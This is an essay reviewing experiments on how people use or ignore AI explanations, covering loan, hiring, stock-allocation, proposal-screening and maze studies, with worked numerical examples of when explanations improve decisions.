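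In Dell'Acqua's 2022 study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those using an 85% accurate system did worse than those using a 75% accurate one, and spent less time and effort on the task. They apparently relied on the system too much, whereas people in the hotel study had relied on theirs too little. In both studies, the system's accuracy alone did not reliably predict how well people did with it.

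The same arithmetic shows how a less accurate system could be better for patients. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time. If an opaque system is right 95% of the time but she accepts its answer in only 30% of disagreements, her accuracy rises to 84.5%. If another system is right only 90% of the time but she accepts its answer in 60% of disagreements because she can follow its reasons, her accuracy rises to 86%.

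London's argument allows for this, since it makes an exception for simpler systems whose benefits outweigh their errors. The evidence that explanations have this effect is mixed. Buijsman concedes that common types of explanation, such as scores showing which inputs mattered most, have done little or nothing for people's performance. He thinks this is because they fail to improve understanding, and cites a few studies in which explanations designed for the task made errors easier to catch. He also accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results, its outcomes give no reason not to use it. A hospital could settle this for two particular systems by measuring how its doctors perform with each.

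Buijsman also argues that explanations matter even when they don't improve outcomes at the time of the decision, because people need to be able to contest decisions about them. Someone who accepts the facts but disputes the reasoning has to know what the reasoning was. This applies most clearly to hiring and criminal justice, where the jurors also gave explanation more weight. He concludes that organisations should avoid letting opaque AI come close to making the final decision, but can use it in a supporting role if a person can explain the decision without referring to the AI. The lung radiologists at Urbanside could do this because they examined each marked spot themselves before reporting it.

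### Whether explanation costs accuracy

Critics and defenders of explanation often both assume that making an algorithm explainable makes it less accurate. In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explanation. A simple model that uses age, weight and a few other factors is easy to explain, while a deep neural network that combines hundreds of variables may be more accurate but impossible to follow.

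The trade-off has some basis in logic. Requiring a simple model can't raise the best achievable accuracy, because a developer free to choose any model could also choose a simple one. But it may not lower that accuracy either, if a simple model captures all the patterns that matter. In practice a complex model can even be less accurate, for example when it learns accidental patterns from a small dataset.

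The loss of accuracy from using an explainable model has to be measured for each task. *It's Just Not That Simple*, a 2022 study by Bell and colleagues, measured it for machine learning in public policy. Buijsman cites this study and three others as failing to find a clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability. This is evidence against a general trade-off, but one may still exist for particular tasks, and it is probably more common with medical images than with a short table of facts about a person.

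Developers can also leave an accurate model unchanged and add a second program that explains its outputs. This avoids the loss of accuracy, but Hatherley and colleagues warn that such explanations only approximate what the model does. If a doctor disagrees with a high-risk result from a breast scan, for instance, highlighting the part of the scan that led to it gives her little reason to change her mind.

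London's argument and the public's preference for accuracy give a reason to do without explanation only if explaining makes the AI less accurate at the task in question. Nussberger and colleagues told the people using the slider that more accurate AI is often less explainable, and the jurors had to say whether AI should explain itself "even if that results in less accurate decisions". A developer who cites these answers to defend an opaque system should first have built an explainable one and compared the accuracy of the two systems.

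## People who could see the reasons and did not look

Some researchers asked people how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation, but those people never had to read one. Other researchers measured demand through people's choices, giving them an algorithm's output and an explanation they could open, pay for or ignore. In two of these experiments, about half ignored the explanation. Some were avoiding what it might reveal, but most seem to have had more ordinary reasons.

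### Loan officers who wanted the score but not the reasons

Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, ran experiments with real loans for *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), an update of a 2025 working paper. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and considered pairs of unemployed people who had asked for $10,000. Under Chan's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), the answers of a randomly selected participant would determine whether the lender approved the loans, and Chan would exclude anyone who had not understood this.

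*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), an article about the study, reports that the study had 2,512 participants. For each pair of borrowers, an AI rated one's chance of default at less than 10% and the other's at more than 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both loans.

Many of them could also choose whether to see an explanation of the risk score, and some could choose whether to see the score at all. About 80% chose to see the score but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the December 2025 version.

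Chan gave one group of participants a fixed 50-cent bonus and offered the other a dollar that depended on repayment. The repayment group asked for the risk scores more often than the fixed-pay group but also skipped the explanation more often, especially after a hint that it might involve race and gender. When the hint mentioned only financial factors, the difference between the groups faded.

The summaries differ on the size of the gap. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports about 10 percentage points in the condition that drew attention to fairness. The research library Altiorem gives 8.8 points, or 19.5%, in its summary *Preference for explainable AI*, which has the same title as the 2026 version. If 8.8 points is a 19.5% increase, about 45% of the fixed-pay group skipped the explanation, compared with about 54% of the repayment group.

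Someone who earns a dollar if the loan is repaid might skip the explanation because the score is enough to choose a borrower. To test this, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. The score was just as useful and the explanation took as much effort to read, but the difference between the two groups almost disappeared. The bonus therefore seems to have made people avoid information about race and gender in particular. A loan officer who doesn't know that the AI marked a borrower down for her race can take the dollar without seeing herself as discriminating.

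According to Altiorem, people who learned from the explanation that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk were 7.4 percentage points (40.6%) more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. This implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%, so roughly three-quarters still treated them unequally. Their estimates of the AI's future accuracy did not explain the rise. Those who changed their decisions apparently overrode a recommendation they still thought was accurate because they objected to how the AI had reached it. The usual measures of appropriate reliance would count this as a mistake whenever the AI's prediction was correct, whatever the reason.

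If the people who avoided the explanation because of the bonus were no easier to persuade than anyone else, their avoidance would have changed about 0.65% of decisions (8.8% × 7.4%). The true figure is probably higher, because people who expect an explanation to change their mind have the most reason to avoid it. It can't be higher than 8.8% if the effect of the bonus is no larger than Altiorem reports.

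Loan officers who stayed ignorant still faced other people's disapproval. Chan let participants reduce the bonus of someone who had made a selfish decision, at a small cost to themselves. They took 13.3% of the earnings of repayment-group members who had accepted biased recommendations. Penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had influenced the recommendations.

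Real loan officers may have much more than a dollar to gain from not knowing. They also have managers, auditors and rejected applicants who may ask for reasons later, which the online participants did not. The experiment is good evidence that incentives can make people avoid an explanation, but it is a poor guide to how many bank employees would do so.

The bonus also explains only a small part of the skipping, since about 45% of people skipped the explanation even when they had nothing to gain by skipping it. The rate was similar in an experiment that did not involve race or gender, described in Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*. Tracy Jenkin and colleagues had 363 business students set the nightly price of an imaginary rental property. Each student then received a recommendation from either a person or an AI to raise or lower the price, and could ask for an explanation.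 All the recommendations would have increased the students' expected revenue. Only half asked for an explanation, and they asked an AI less often than a person. The researchers suggest that people consider an AI better with data but less likely to give an explanation they could understand.

### An explanation that became more useful and fetched a lower price

Chan's second experiment left fairness out and tested whether people recognise when an explanation would help them. Participants guessed whether a real borrower had repaid a loan, and could earn a bonus for a correct guess. The AI had labelled the borrower high risk. Participants could pay to see the main feature behind that label, such as a two-year gap in employment.

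Participants named a price at the start and again after receiving a private note, which revealed that the borrower had spent the gap on an accredited training programme. The AI had been trained on data in which such gaps usually meant someone had lost their job, so it could not have identified this one as harmless.

The note makes the explanation more useful, because the participant needs the explanation to tell whether the gap was the main reason for the high-risk label. If it was, she now has grounds to reject the label, but if the main reason was something else, such as heavy debt, the label stands.

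We can calculate the gain in the same way as the value of knowing where a tool is weak, here using invented numbers. Suppose the gap is the main reason for the label in 40 of 100 such cases. Without the note, the participant thinks each of these borrowers has a 10% chance of having repaid, whatever the main reason. With the note, she raises that estimate to 80% if the gap is the main reason and keeps it at 10% otherwise.

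| | Correct guesses without the explanation | Correct guesses with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the private note | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| After the private note | 62 of 100 | 86 of 100 |

Before the note, she guesses "default" every time, with or without the explanation. After it, she would still guess "default" if she had no explanation, but would expect to be right in only 8 of the 40 cases where the gap was the reason and 54 of the other 60, or 62 in total. With the explanation, she can guess "repaid" in those 40 cases and expect to be right in 32 of them, which raises the total to 86. If a correct guess pays a dollar, the explanation is now worth an average of 24 cents per guess, when before the note it was worth nothing beyond satisfying her curiosity.

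Chan's participants, by contrast, offered 25.6% less for the explanation after reading the note. Someone who had offered 20 cents would now offer about 15.

These offers should be honest, because Chan used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, a pricing method that gives people no reason to bluff. The participant states the most she would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her offer, she buys the explanation at the drawn price. If it is higher, she pays nothing and doesn't see the explanation. If the explanation is worth 20 cents to her, her best strategy is to offer exactly 20, because if she offers 30, she might have to pay 25, and if she offers 10, she might miss the chance to buy it for 15.

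Some participants received guidance that took them through two cases, one in which the gap was the main reason for the label and one in which it was not. Their offers rose by 23.7% after the note. Chan concludes that people fail to think through what they would do in each case. They may have taken the note as a complete answer ("the gap was harmless, so the AI is wrong") and forgotten that the label might have nothing to do with the gap.

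The drop could have other causes. Under Chan's plan for this experiment, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), everyone made the offer without the note first, so people could have been less curious the second time. But the guided participants named their prices in the same order, and theirs went up. The plan also included a check on curiosity, in which some participants could see the explanation only after making their final guess, when it could no longer help them earn the bonus. More seriously, guidance about when an explanation is useful may also lead people to think the experimenter wants them to value it.

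If Chan is right, how often people choose to see an explanation can be a poor measure of its usefulness. The people who undervalued the explanation in Chan's study had information that the algorithm lacked, as doctors often do about their patients. A hospital that counted how often its doctors opened explanations might therefore wrongly conclude that the doctors didn't need them. Before removing the explanations, the hospital could show the doctors a case in which the explanation and the patient's history together reveal an error.

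### An instruction hidden in the explanation

People can ignore an explanation even when it appears on the screen by default. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, a study designed to test how different explanations affect trust. They had assumed that participants would read the explanations.

Participants predicted whether each of 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, based on data including their grades, family background and debts. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants received no explanation. Others saw which data had mattered most to the AI, shown through coloured highlighting in the table, a bar chart or a written text. The analysis covers 283 people.

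In the later round of the study, the researchers hid inside one explanation an instruction to choose the answer that was wrong according to both the data and the AI. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. Across the study, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

Spillner and colleagues at first suspected that hardly anyone had taken the task seriously, and looked for careless participants to exclude. They found no distinct group of unusually fast people, and those who decided quickly were right about as often as those who took longer.

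| Time taken for the choice | First choice correct | Final choice correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2 seconds | 65.4% | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 64.6% | 66.8% |

The participants also did about as well as people who had done the task in a laboratory, and their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions. Finally, the researchers had placed the instruction in the easiest case of the set. Everyone tested had already chosen the correct answer, and the AI agreed with them, so they had little need to study its reasons.

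People made their first choices without help, so the accuracy of those choices is reasonable evidence of effort. The improvement afterwards is weaker evidence, since someone who always copied the AI would have been right in 73% of cases without reading anything. The table can't show that skimming is as good as reading, because people probably spent longest on the hardest cases. Someone who checks the longest bars in a chart has used the explanation even if she misses an instruction hidden in it. Spillner and colleagues consider the instruction too well hidden to test whether people were making an effort.

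Participants took about half as long (54%) to make their final choice when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. Spending more time on disagreements is sensible. If a person is right 65.5% of the time, the AI is right 73% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 84% of the time, but when they disagree the AI is right only about 59% of the time. The person and the AI would still both be wrong in about nine cases out of 100, and in more if the same cases are hard for both. An explanation that revealed a silly reason could expose such an error, but only to someone who read it. Participants abandoned a choice the AI had agreed with in just 0.68% of cases.

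People may not have spent all the extra time after a disagreement reading. The proportional increase was about as large for people who had no explanation to read, so some of the time must have gone into looking at the data again or wondering whom to believe. Spillner and colleagues recorded time but not where people looked. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) describes a simulation that measured where physicians looked. They paid more attention to unsafe AI recommendations than to safe ones, but they did not pay more attention to the explanations when the recommendations were unsafe. They still stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, so they evidently had other ways of noticing that something was wrong.

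Software engineers gave a similar account of coding agents, which write and change code for them. These agents can display a chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works towards an answer. In *Useful but Unwieldy* (2026), engineers described this text as too long and repetitive, and one compared it to an agent "talking to itself". They went back to it when they noticed an error in the agent's answer and wanted to find the cause. This can help them fix that error, but is unlikely to help them find others they have missed.

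Longer reading did not reliably lead to better judgement in Spillner and colleagues' study. Participants spent about four times as long on their final choice when they had a written explanation as when they had none, and were also more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Among those with no previous experience of AI, written explanations led people to switch in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and almost as often (73.3%) where they had been right and the AI was wrong. These percentages describe small subgroups, so another study could easily find different ones.

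Explanations can also draw attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people using an AI to plan nurses' shifts. They welcomed the explanations and looked at them, but looked less at the shift plan they were deciding about. The explanations did not significantly change how much of the AI's advice they accepted or how confident they felt. Reading the explanation may have been a poor use of time for a planner who could have found a clash by looking at the shift plan.

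### Users who asked who had made the score

People can also overlook provenance. In 2021, Schulz, Rauenbusch and colleagues tested designs for a website that scores the credibility of news articles (*User Experience Design for Automatic Credibility Assessment of News Content About COVID-19*, 2022). Its algorithm uses features of the writing, such as spelling and emotional language.

Six people tried an early design in interviews. They repeatedly asked where the score came from, and one wanted to know who had decided that an article was trustworthy. Another assumed the website's staff had checked the facts by hand. In response, the designers added a panel that named the European Language Grid as responsible for the infrastructure, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence for the implementation, and "the scientific community" for the concept.

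Fifty other people then completed an online survey about the new design. The survey showed a short article about cultural vouchers for young Spaniards beside an invented credibility score of 83%. When asked who had created the score, some respondents still didn't know, even though the names were in the panel. Schulz and colleagues write in their results that "some" did not know while most mentioned the organisations in the panel, but in their discussion they write that "many" did not know.

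They conclude that users tend to ask for more information without necessarily using it. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the people who received the answer were not the ones who had asked the question. The answer was also confusing. It gave three names with three roles, which did not make it obvious who created the score, and "the scientific community" does not identify anyone. Someone who read the panel carefully might still have answered "I don't know".

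The respondents were more bothered by the absence of the article's author, source and date. The designers had removed these so that people would concentrate on the score, but many respondents asked for them. A reader who doesn't know who wrote an article gains little from knowing who built the algorithm that judged its writing. Most respondents said the score had not influenced their opinion, and one pointed out that correct grammar is no evidence of credibility.

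As in the pathology project, the early interviews identified a real question, but the first attempt to answer it failed. The pathology developers' first attempt was to provide performance figures. In both projects, the designers could have checked whether users could answer a simple question with the new material, such as "Who is responsible if this score is wrong?", before assuming that it met the need.

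### Three motives for wanting to know

A log of what users opened may not show whether someone avoided an explanation, undervalued it or skimmed it. Asking what a person expects to gain from information helps separate these cases. *How people decide what they want to know* (Sharot and Sunstein, 2020) proposes that people consider how information would affect their actions, their feelings and their understanding of the world. Each expected effect can be positive, negative or zero, and people combine the three to judge whether to look.

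In *Would You Want to Know?*, Sharot and Sunstein illustrate the theory with the story of Sunstein's father, whose doctors found a fatal brain tumour. His wife told him the tests had shown nothing serious. The truth would have made him miserable, he could have done nothing about the disease, and she may have thought the news would add little to his understanding. Sunstein also worked on American rules requiring restaurants and cinemas to display calories, and he recalls a friend complaining that he had ruined popcorn.

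Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, tested the theory in five studies with 543 people. In the first, participants imagined that friends and family had rated them on 40 traits, such as intelligence, and said which ratings they would want to see. They wanted a rating more if they thought it would be useful, expected to feel better for knowing it, or often thought about the trait, which was the researchers' measure of the motive to understand. The three motives together predicted the answers better than any one or two of them. Feeling was the strongest motive for 27.5% of participants, understanding for about 26% and usefulness for 20%, and the rest had no clearly strongest motive. Because participants only stated wishes about imaginary ratings, the study doesn't show which real ratings people would choose to see.

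In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) apply the theory to AI. They argue that developers should consider when users want an explanation, and that users can misjudge its value in predictable ways. Their position paper presents no new data.

| Motive | What the user asks herself | How she may misjudge it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness | Will this help me decide or act? | Overrates her power to change the outcome, or trusts the system so much that she sees no need to check |
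| Feeling | How will knowing this make me feel? | Assumes that nothing will go wrong, or expects bad news to hurt more than it would |
| Understanding | Does this fit what I already know? | Thinks she already understands the system, or wants only what confirms her view |

The feeling motive fits Chan's loan experiment well. When he replaced race and gender with phone numbers, he removed the uncomfortable subject without changing how useful the score was, and the effect of the bonus almost disappeared. But feeling can't account for the large share of people on fixed pay who skipped the explanation. Many of them probably thought it useless, since the AI had already put one borrower's risk below 10% and the other's above 90%.

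Chan's second experiment is about usefulness, but the participants made an error that Beretta and Rinzivillo don't list. They had a new fact and failed to see that its importance depended on something they could still find out. They could make this error without trusting the AI too much or believing they understood it. Because guidance raised their offers, this kind of neglect may be easier to correct than avoidance. A loan officer who avoids an explanation already knows what it could change, so guidance about its usefulness might only confirm her reasons for not opening it.

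Spillner and colleagues' results also suggest that people respond to usefulness, because participants took longer over their final choice when they had more to decide. The results fit less well with another of Beretta and Rinzivillo's suggestions, that users may study an explanation closely when it supports what they already believe. Spillner's participants moved on quickly when the AI agreed with them. Perhaps people look for confirmation mainly on subjects where they care about being right, such as politics, and probably few of these participants cared much whether an unknown Portuguese student graduated.

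For the news website, the understanding motive could explain why people asked who had made the score, but not why some failed to find the answer in the panel. The theory is about the decision to seek information, so it explains little about why someone who has looked is still confused. It also can't explain why the shift planners looked at explanations that made no measurable difference to their decisions.

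None of these experiments on AI asked participants beforehand how useful or upsetting they expected an explanation to be. Without such ratings, the theory can fit almost any result, because each motive can work in either direction and people can misjudge all three. Kelly and Sharot avoided this problem by collecting ratings for every item. Someone repeating Chan's loan experiment could do the same and check whether the participants who expected to feel worst were the ones who skipped the explanation.

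The three motives also leave out the effort of reading. The software engineers objected more to the length of the chain of thought than to its content. Effort also affects whether people click the links under an AI search answer. If an explanation has a one in ten chance of changing a decision, a user may reasonably read one line but not a page. A developer whose users skip a page-long explanation could try a one-line version before concluding that they don't want reasons.

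## Stock allocators and proposal screeners who were given the reasons

Reading an explanation may not help people make better decisions. Two field experiments tested this. At a fashion company, staff who decide how much stock to send to each shop followed an algorithm's advice less often when they could see how it worked. In a competition for health projects, screeners were more likely to follow an AI's advice to reject an entry when it came with written reasons. Neither group made better decisions when given the explanations.

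### A rule simple enough to argue with

Tapestry, a New York company, owned Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman at the time of the study. Its allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. A shop runs out if they send too few and is left with unsold stock if they send too many. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared how allocators used two algorithms that performed similarly.

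Brown describes the two algorithms in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management. For half of the decisions, allocators received recommendations based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which anyone can compute with a calculator. For the other half, the recommendations came from a much harder-to-interpret machine-learning model that used the last 16 weeks of data and other information, such as promotions and holidays.

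When allocators felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more of the machine-learning model's recommendations and performed better with them. Overruling the simple rule led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and less revenue. Brown reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so they could have been large or trivial for a company like Tapestry.

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made decisions with the algorithms. Both algorithms had recommended quantities that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement. With the simple rule, allocators tried to work out where the number had come from. They often made up a story connecting the sales figures to the recommendation, then overruled the recommendation. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", which means rejecting a recommendation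 because you think you understand the processes behind it better than you do.

Suppose a shop sold 10 handbags three weeks ago, 10 the week after and 20 last week. The rule weights those weeks at 20%, 30% and 50%, so it recommends sending 2 + 3 + 10 = 15 bags. The allocator had expected to send 10, and she can see that last week's sales raised the number. She remembers that it rained, decides that the rain drove shoppers indoors, and sends 10. A colleague might credit the new window display and send 20. Both know how the rule arrived at 15, but they disagree about whether last week's sales will continue, and the rule contains no information about that.

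Sometimes the story is true, since an allocator may know about a local festival that isn't in any algorithm's data. If sending five bags too few costs as much as sending five too many, sending 10 is better only if the story is right more than half the time. The stockouts and lower revenue suggest that Tapestry's allocators were not right often enough.

The allocators knew that colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, and this reassured them. DeStefano and colleagues think allocators accepted its recommendations more often because of this involvement combined with their inability to interrogate the model. The models also used different data. An allocator who knew that the simple rule ignored holidays had a good reason to distrust it in December. Given these differences, the higher acceptance doesn't show that companies should hide their rules. A cleaner test would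 have shown allocators the same recommendations with and without the rule behind them.

Who tested a model is part of its provenance, and at Tapestry knowing this seems to have made people more willing to accept advice than seeing the rule did. But colleagues' involvement would probably have made people more willing to accept a bad model too, unless those colleagues had caught its faults.

Zara, another fashion retailer, had more success with a different kind of information. Its managers often deviated from a tool that recommended prices, especially when it gave them too many recommendations to check. According to IESE Insight, a business school publication, they followed the tool more after Zara gave them feedback on the revenue they had achieved and made that feedback easier to interpret. The effect was strongest among those who had overridden the tool most. Whereas Tapestry's rule showed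 only how the algorithm calculated a number, Zara's feedback showed managers the results of their own decisions, which can give those whose overrides lost money a reason to trust their own stories less.

### Reasons for turning a proposal down

MIT Solve, a platform that supports projects with social aims, runs annual competitions for funding. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. In the first round, 228 screeners decided which of 48 entries should advance. OpenAI's GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, recommended whether to pass or fail each entry.

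The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, the model's verdict alone, and the verdict with a written rationale. Because the two AI conditions used the same recommendations, a difference between them is much better evidence about the effect of reasons than the comparison at Tapestry.

The screeners were less expert than some reports suggest. In the trade press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) calls all 228 experienced evaluators, but Lane and colleagues classed only 72 as experts and the other 156 as community screeners. The experts included anyone affiliated with MIT Solve, including its financial sponsors.

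Screeners who had AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those who had none. When the AI failed an entry on subjective criteria, which called for an opinion, screeners followed its advice 12 percentage points more often if they could read the reasons. The reasons had no detectable effect when the AI passed an entry or failed it on objective criteria, which concerned facts a screener could verify. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

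In a later conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners' agreement with the AI depended on how persuasive its reasons were and how consistent they were across criteria. Screeners apparently took coherent reasons as a sign that the verdict was right, but a language model can just as easily write a coherent case for a wrong verdict.

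The researchers judged the quality of the decisions by comparing them with those of four human experts. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's account of the 2026 version of the study, reports that screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time in both AI conditions. Screeners without AI made the same decision as the AI 54% of the time. That is little better than chance for a two-way choice, so they and the AI must have judged the entries quite differently. Agreement may have been so similar in the two AI conditions because the reasons mainly affected one kind of advice, the subjective rejections.

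The two published accounts agree that adding reasons to the AI's verdicts did not improve on the verdicts alone, but they differ on whether verdicts with reasons were better than no AI at all. In the conference version, screeners did better with AI verdicts than without AI, whether or not the verdicts came with reasons. Wright quotes the 2026 version as finding that verdicts alone improved decision quality but verdicts with reasons did not.

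The 2026 version also separates two kinds of error. A false acceptance is an entry that a screener passed but the experts would have failed, and a false rejection is the reverse. Okoone reports that the reasons reduced false acceptances and substantially increased false rejections, but gives no rates for either. The figures below are invented to show how this could happen with 100 entries, 40 of which the experts would pass.

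| | False acceptances | False rejections | Agreement with the experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 24 | 12 | 64% |
| Verdict alone | 16 | 12 | 72% |
| Verdict with reasons | 14 | 22 | 64% |

Agreement with the experts is the same in the first and last rows, but the errors would have different consequences. A weak entry that passes the first round will be examined again, while a good one that fails is out of the competition. If a false rejection counts twice as much as a false acceptance, the weighted error total is 48 without AI, 40 with the verdict alone and 58 with reasons. In fraud detection, where missing a real case may be much worse than investigating an honest customer, a tool that makes people more suspicious could help.

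Agreement with four experts is also an imperfect measure of quality, for the same reason as the labels at Urbanside. Nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded. Lane and colleagues found some evidence that written reasons led screeners to reject unconventional projects with high potential, and experts are probably least reliable on such projects.

The AI did not save time either. Léonard Boussioux, one of the researchers, says in Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically than other screeners did and seemed to look for proof, though they usually ended up agreeing with it. He also says that AI helped people with no knowledge of the subject evaluate proposals as well as experts could, which would help an organisation with few experts and many applications.

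### Why the reasons worked in opposite directions

Tapestry's allocators accepted too little of the simple rule's advice, and MIT Solve's screeners accepted too many of the AI's rejections.

The difference probably has a lot to do with what each group received. Allocators saw the moving average, which was the actual calculation behind the recommendation, so they could tell which number had led to a bad one. Screeners saw GPT-4's rationale, which was an argument for its verdict. Lane and colleagues point out that such text does not reveal how the model works, because the model generates both the verdict and the rationale by predicting plausible words. The rationale may therefore not explain the verdict at all, but a screener who reads only the argument for one side is likely to be persuaded by it.

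Allocators also started with a quantity in mind and knew things about shops and products that could support it, whereas screeners had to judge an unfamiliar project on criteria such as novelty and may have had no firm opinion for the AI to contradict. The experts at MIT Solve responded to the reasons much as the other screeners did, although they might be expected to resist more. This is only weak evidence against the idea that firmer opinions lead to more resistance, since an expert such as a financial sponsor may know little about health projects.

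Rejection may also be easier to justify than approval, because it commits nobody to spending money and nobody will later blame the screener for a project that never happened. A screener with a vague sense that an entry is weak can use the AI's reasons as her own justification. The researchers link this to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Tapestry's allocators had no equally safe choice, because sending too few bags and sending too many both have a visible cost.

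Despite these differences, people in both experiments seem to have relied on a convincing explanation instead of evidence. The allocators wrote the explanation themselves and the screeners received it from the AI, but it did not help either group tell good advice from bad.

The MIT Solve study suggests that future systems could give reasons both for accepting an entry and for rejecting it. This would remove the advantage a decision has when it is the only one supported by reasons. It might not improve accuracy, however, because a screener who can't check either set of reasons may choose the one that fits her first impression.

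### Results from other experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. For example, if a person is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, they might be right 85% of the time together. The combination's losses were in tasks that involved making decisions.

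Displaying an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how the combination performed. This agrees with the MIT Solve result, and with Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that high confidence scores changed what people believed more than what they did. But if explanations make some people too sceptical and others too trusting, the pooled average can be near zero even though both groups are harmed. A company therefore can't conclude from the average that the explanations in its own tool are harmless.

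Explanations can also change which advice people reject without making their rejections more accurate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues compared explanations that highlighted gender with ones that highlighted information relevant to the task. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gender highlighted, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than the others, so they would disappoint someone who expected to correct a mistake. Someone who objects to such bias on principle, as some of Chan's loan officers apparently did, may still be content to lose some accuracy.

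Doctors may benefit from explanations in a different way. In a study described by the health technology publication DHInsights, physicians who saw explanations written by a language model were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's prediction, but their confidence better matched whether they were right. This would be valuable in a hospital, where a doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are uncertain can order another test or ask a colleague. Experiments that require an immediate answer and count only correct ones would miss much of this benefit, so they may underestimate how much explanations help.

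Better understanding does not necessarily change decisions either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reviews work by Martens and colleagues, who had a language model turn technical explanations into stories. One of the technical methods, SHAP, scores each input by how much it raised or lowered the prediction. General users found the story more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. Those who read the stories also understood the AI's reasoning much better, but they were no more or less likely to agree with the AI.

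Explingo, a system by Zytek and colleagues that the same review describes, uses one language model to write such stories and another to grade them for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. Accuracy here means that the story is faithful to the SHAP output, so a story can get top marks even when the prediction it explains is wrong. Its fluency may then make that prediction harder to doubt.

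Few papers on explainable AI test explanations on people. Bug.hr's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, a Croatian news report, describes how researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on the subject from the past decade. Only 253 mentioned human evaluation, and 126 (0.7%) backed their claims with tests on people. The researchers had expected 30% to 40%. Many of the papers may be about mathematics or software and never needed a human test, but the count still means there is no evidence either way about how most explanation methods affect decisions.

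### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Some researchers think these disappointing results come from the kind of explanation people received. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) draws on dual-process theory to suggest why explanations had done little to reduce overreliance. The theory holds that people mostly think in quick shortcuts and only occasionally reason slowly and carefully. On this account, the remedy is to make people stop and think.

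Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. If an explanation takes as much work to check as the task itself, accepting the AI's answer can be a sensible choice. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. People could check the AI by reading the passage or by studying the summary and explanation. Vasconcelos considered both equally hard, so she was not surprised that people just accepted the AI's answer.

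Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes. An AI named the exit that could be reached from the start, and in some versions it also highlighted the path. Solving a large maze is slow, but checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is quick.

We can work out the benefit with invented numbers. Suppose a correct answer pays a dollar, the AI is right 80% of the time, and its highlighted path crosses a wall whenever its answer is wrong and never when it is right. Solving the maze takes the participant a minute, tracing the path takes ten seconds, and she values her time at 30 cents a minute.

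| What she does | Expected pay | Cost of her time | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the AI's answer | 80 cents | 0 | 80 cents |
| Solves the maze herself | 100 cents | 30 cents | 70 cents |
| Traces the path, and solves the maze only if the path crosses a wall | 100 cents | 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 11 cents | 89 cents |
| Reads for ten seconds about which features of the maze the AI weighed most, then accepts its answer | 80 cents | 5 cents | 75 cents |

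If she has the path, she does best by checking, and she catches every error; otherwise, she does best by accepting every answer, including the wrong ones. The list of features is a good explanation of how the AI works, but using it leaves her worse off than ignoring it, because it doesn't help her check whether this answer is right. This may be one reason so many people skip explanations they could have opened.

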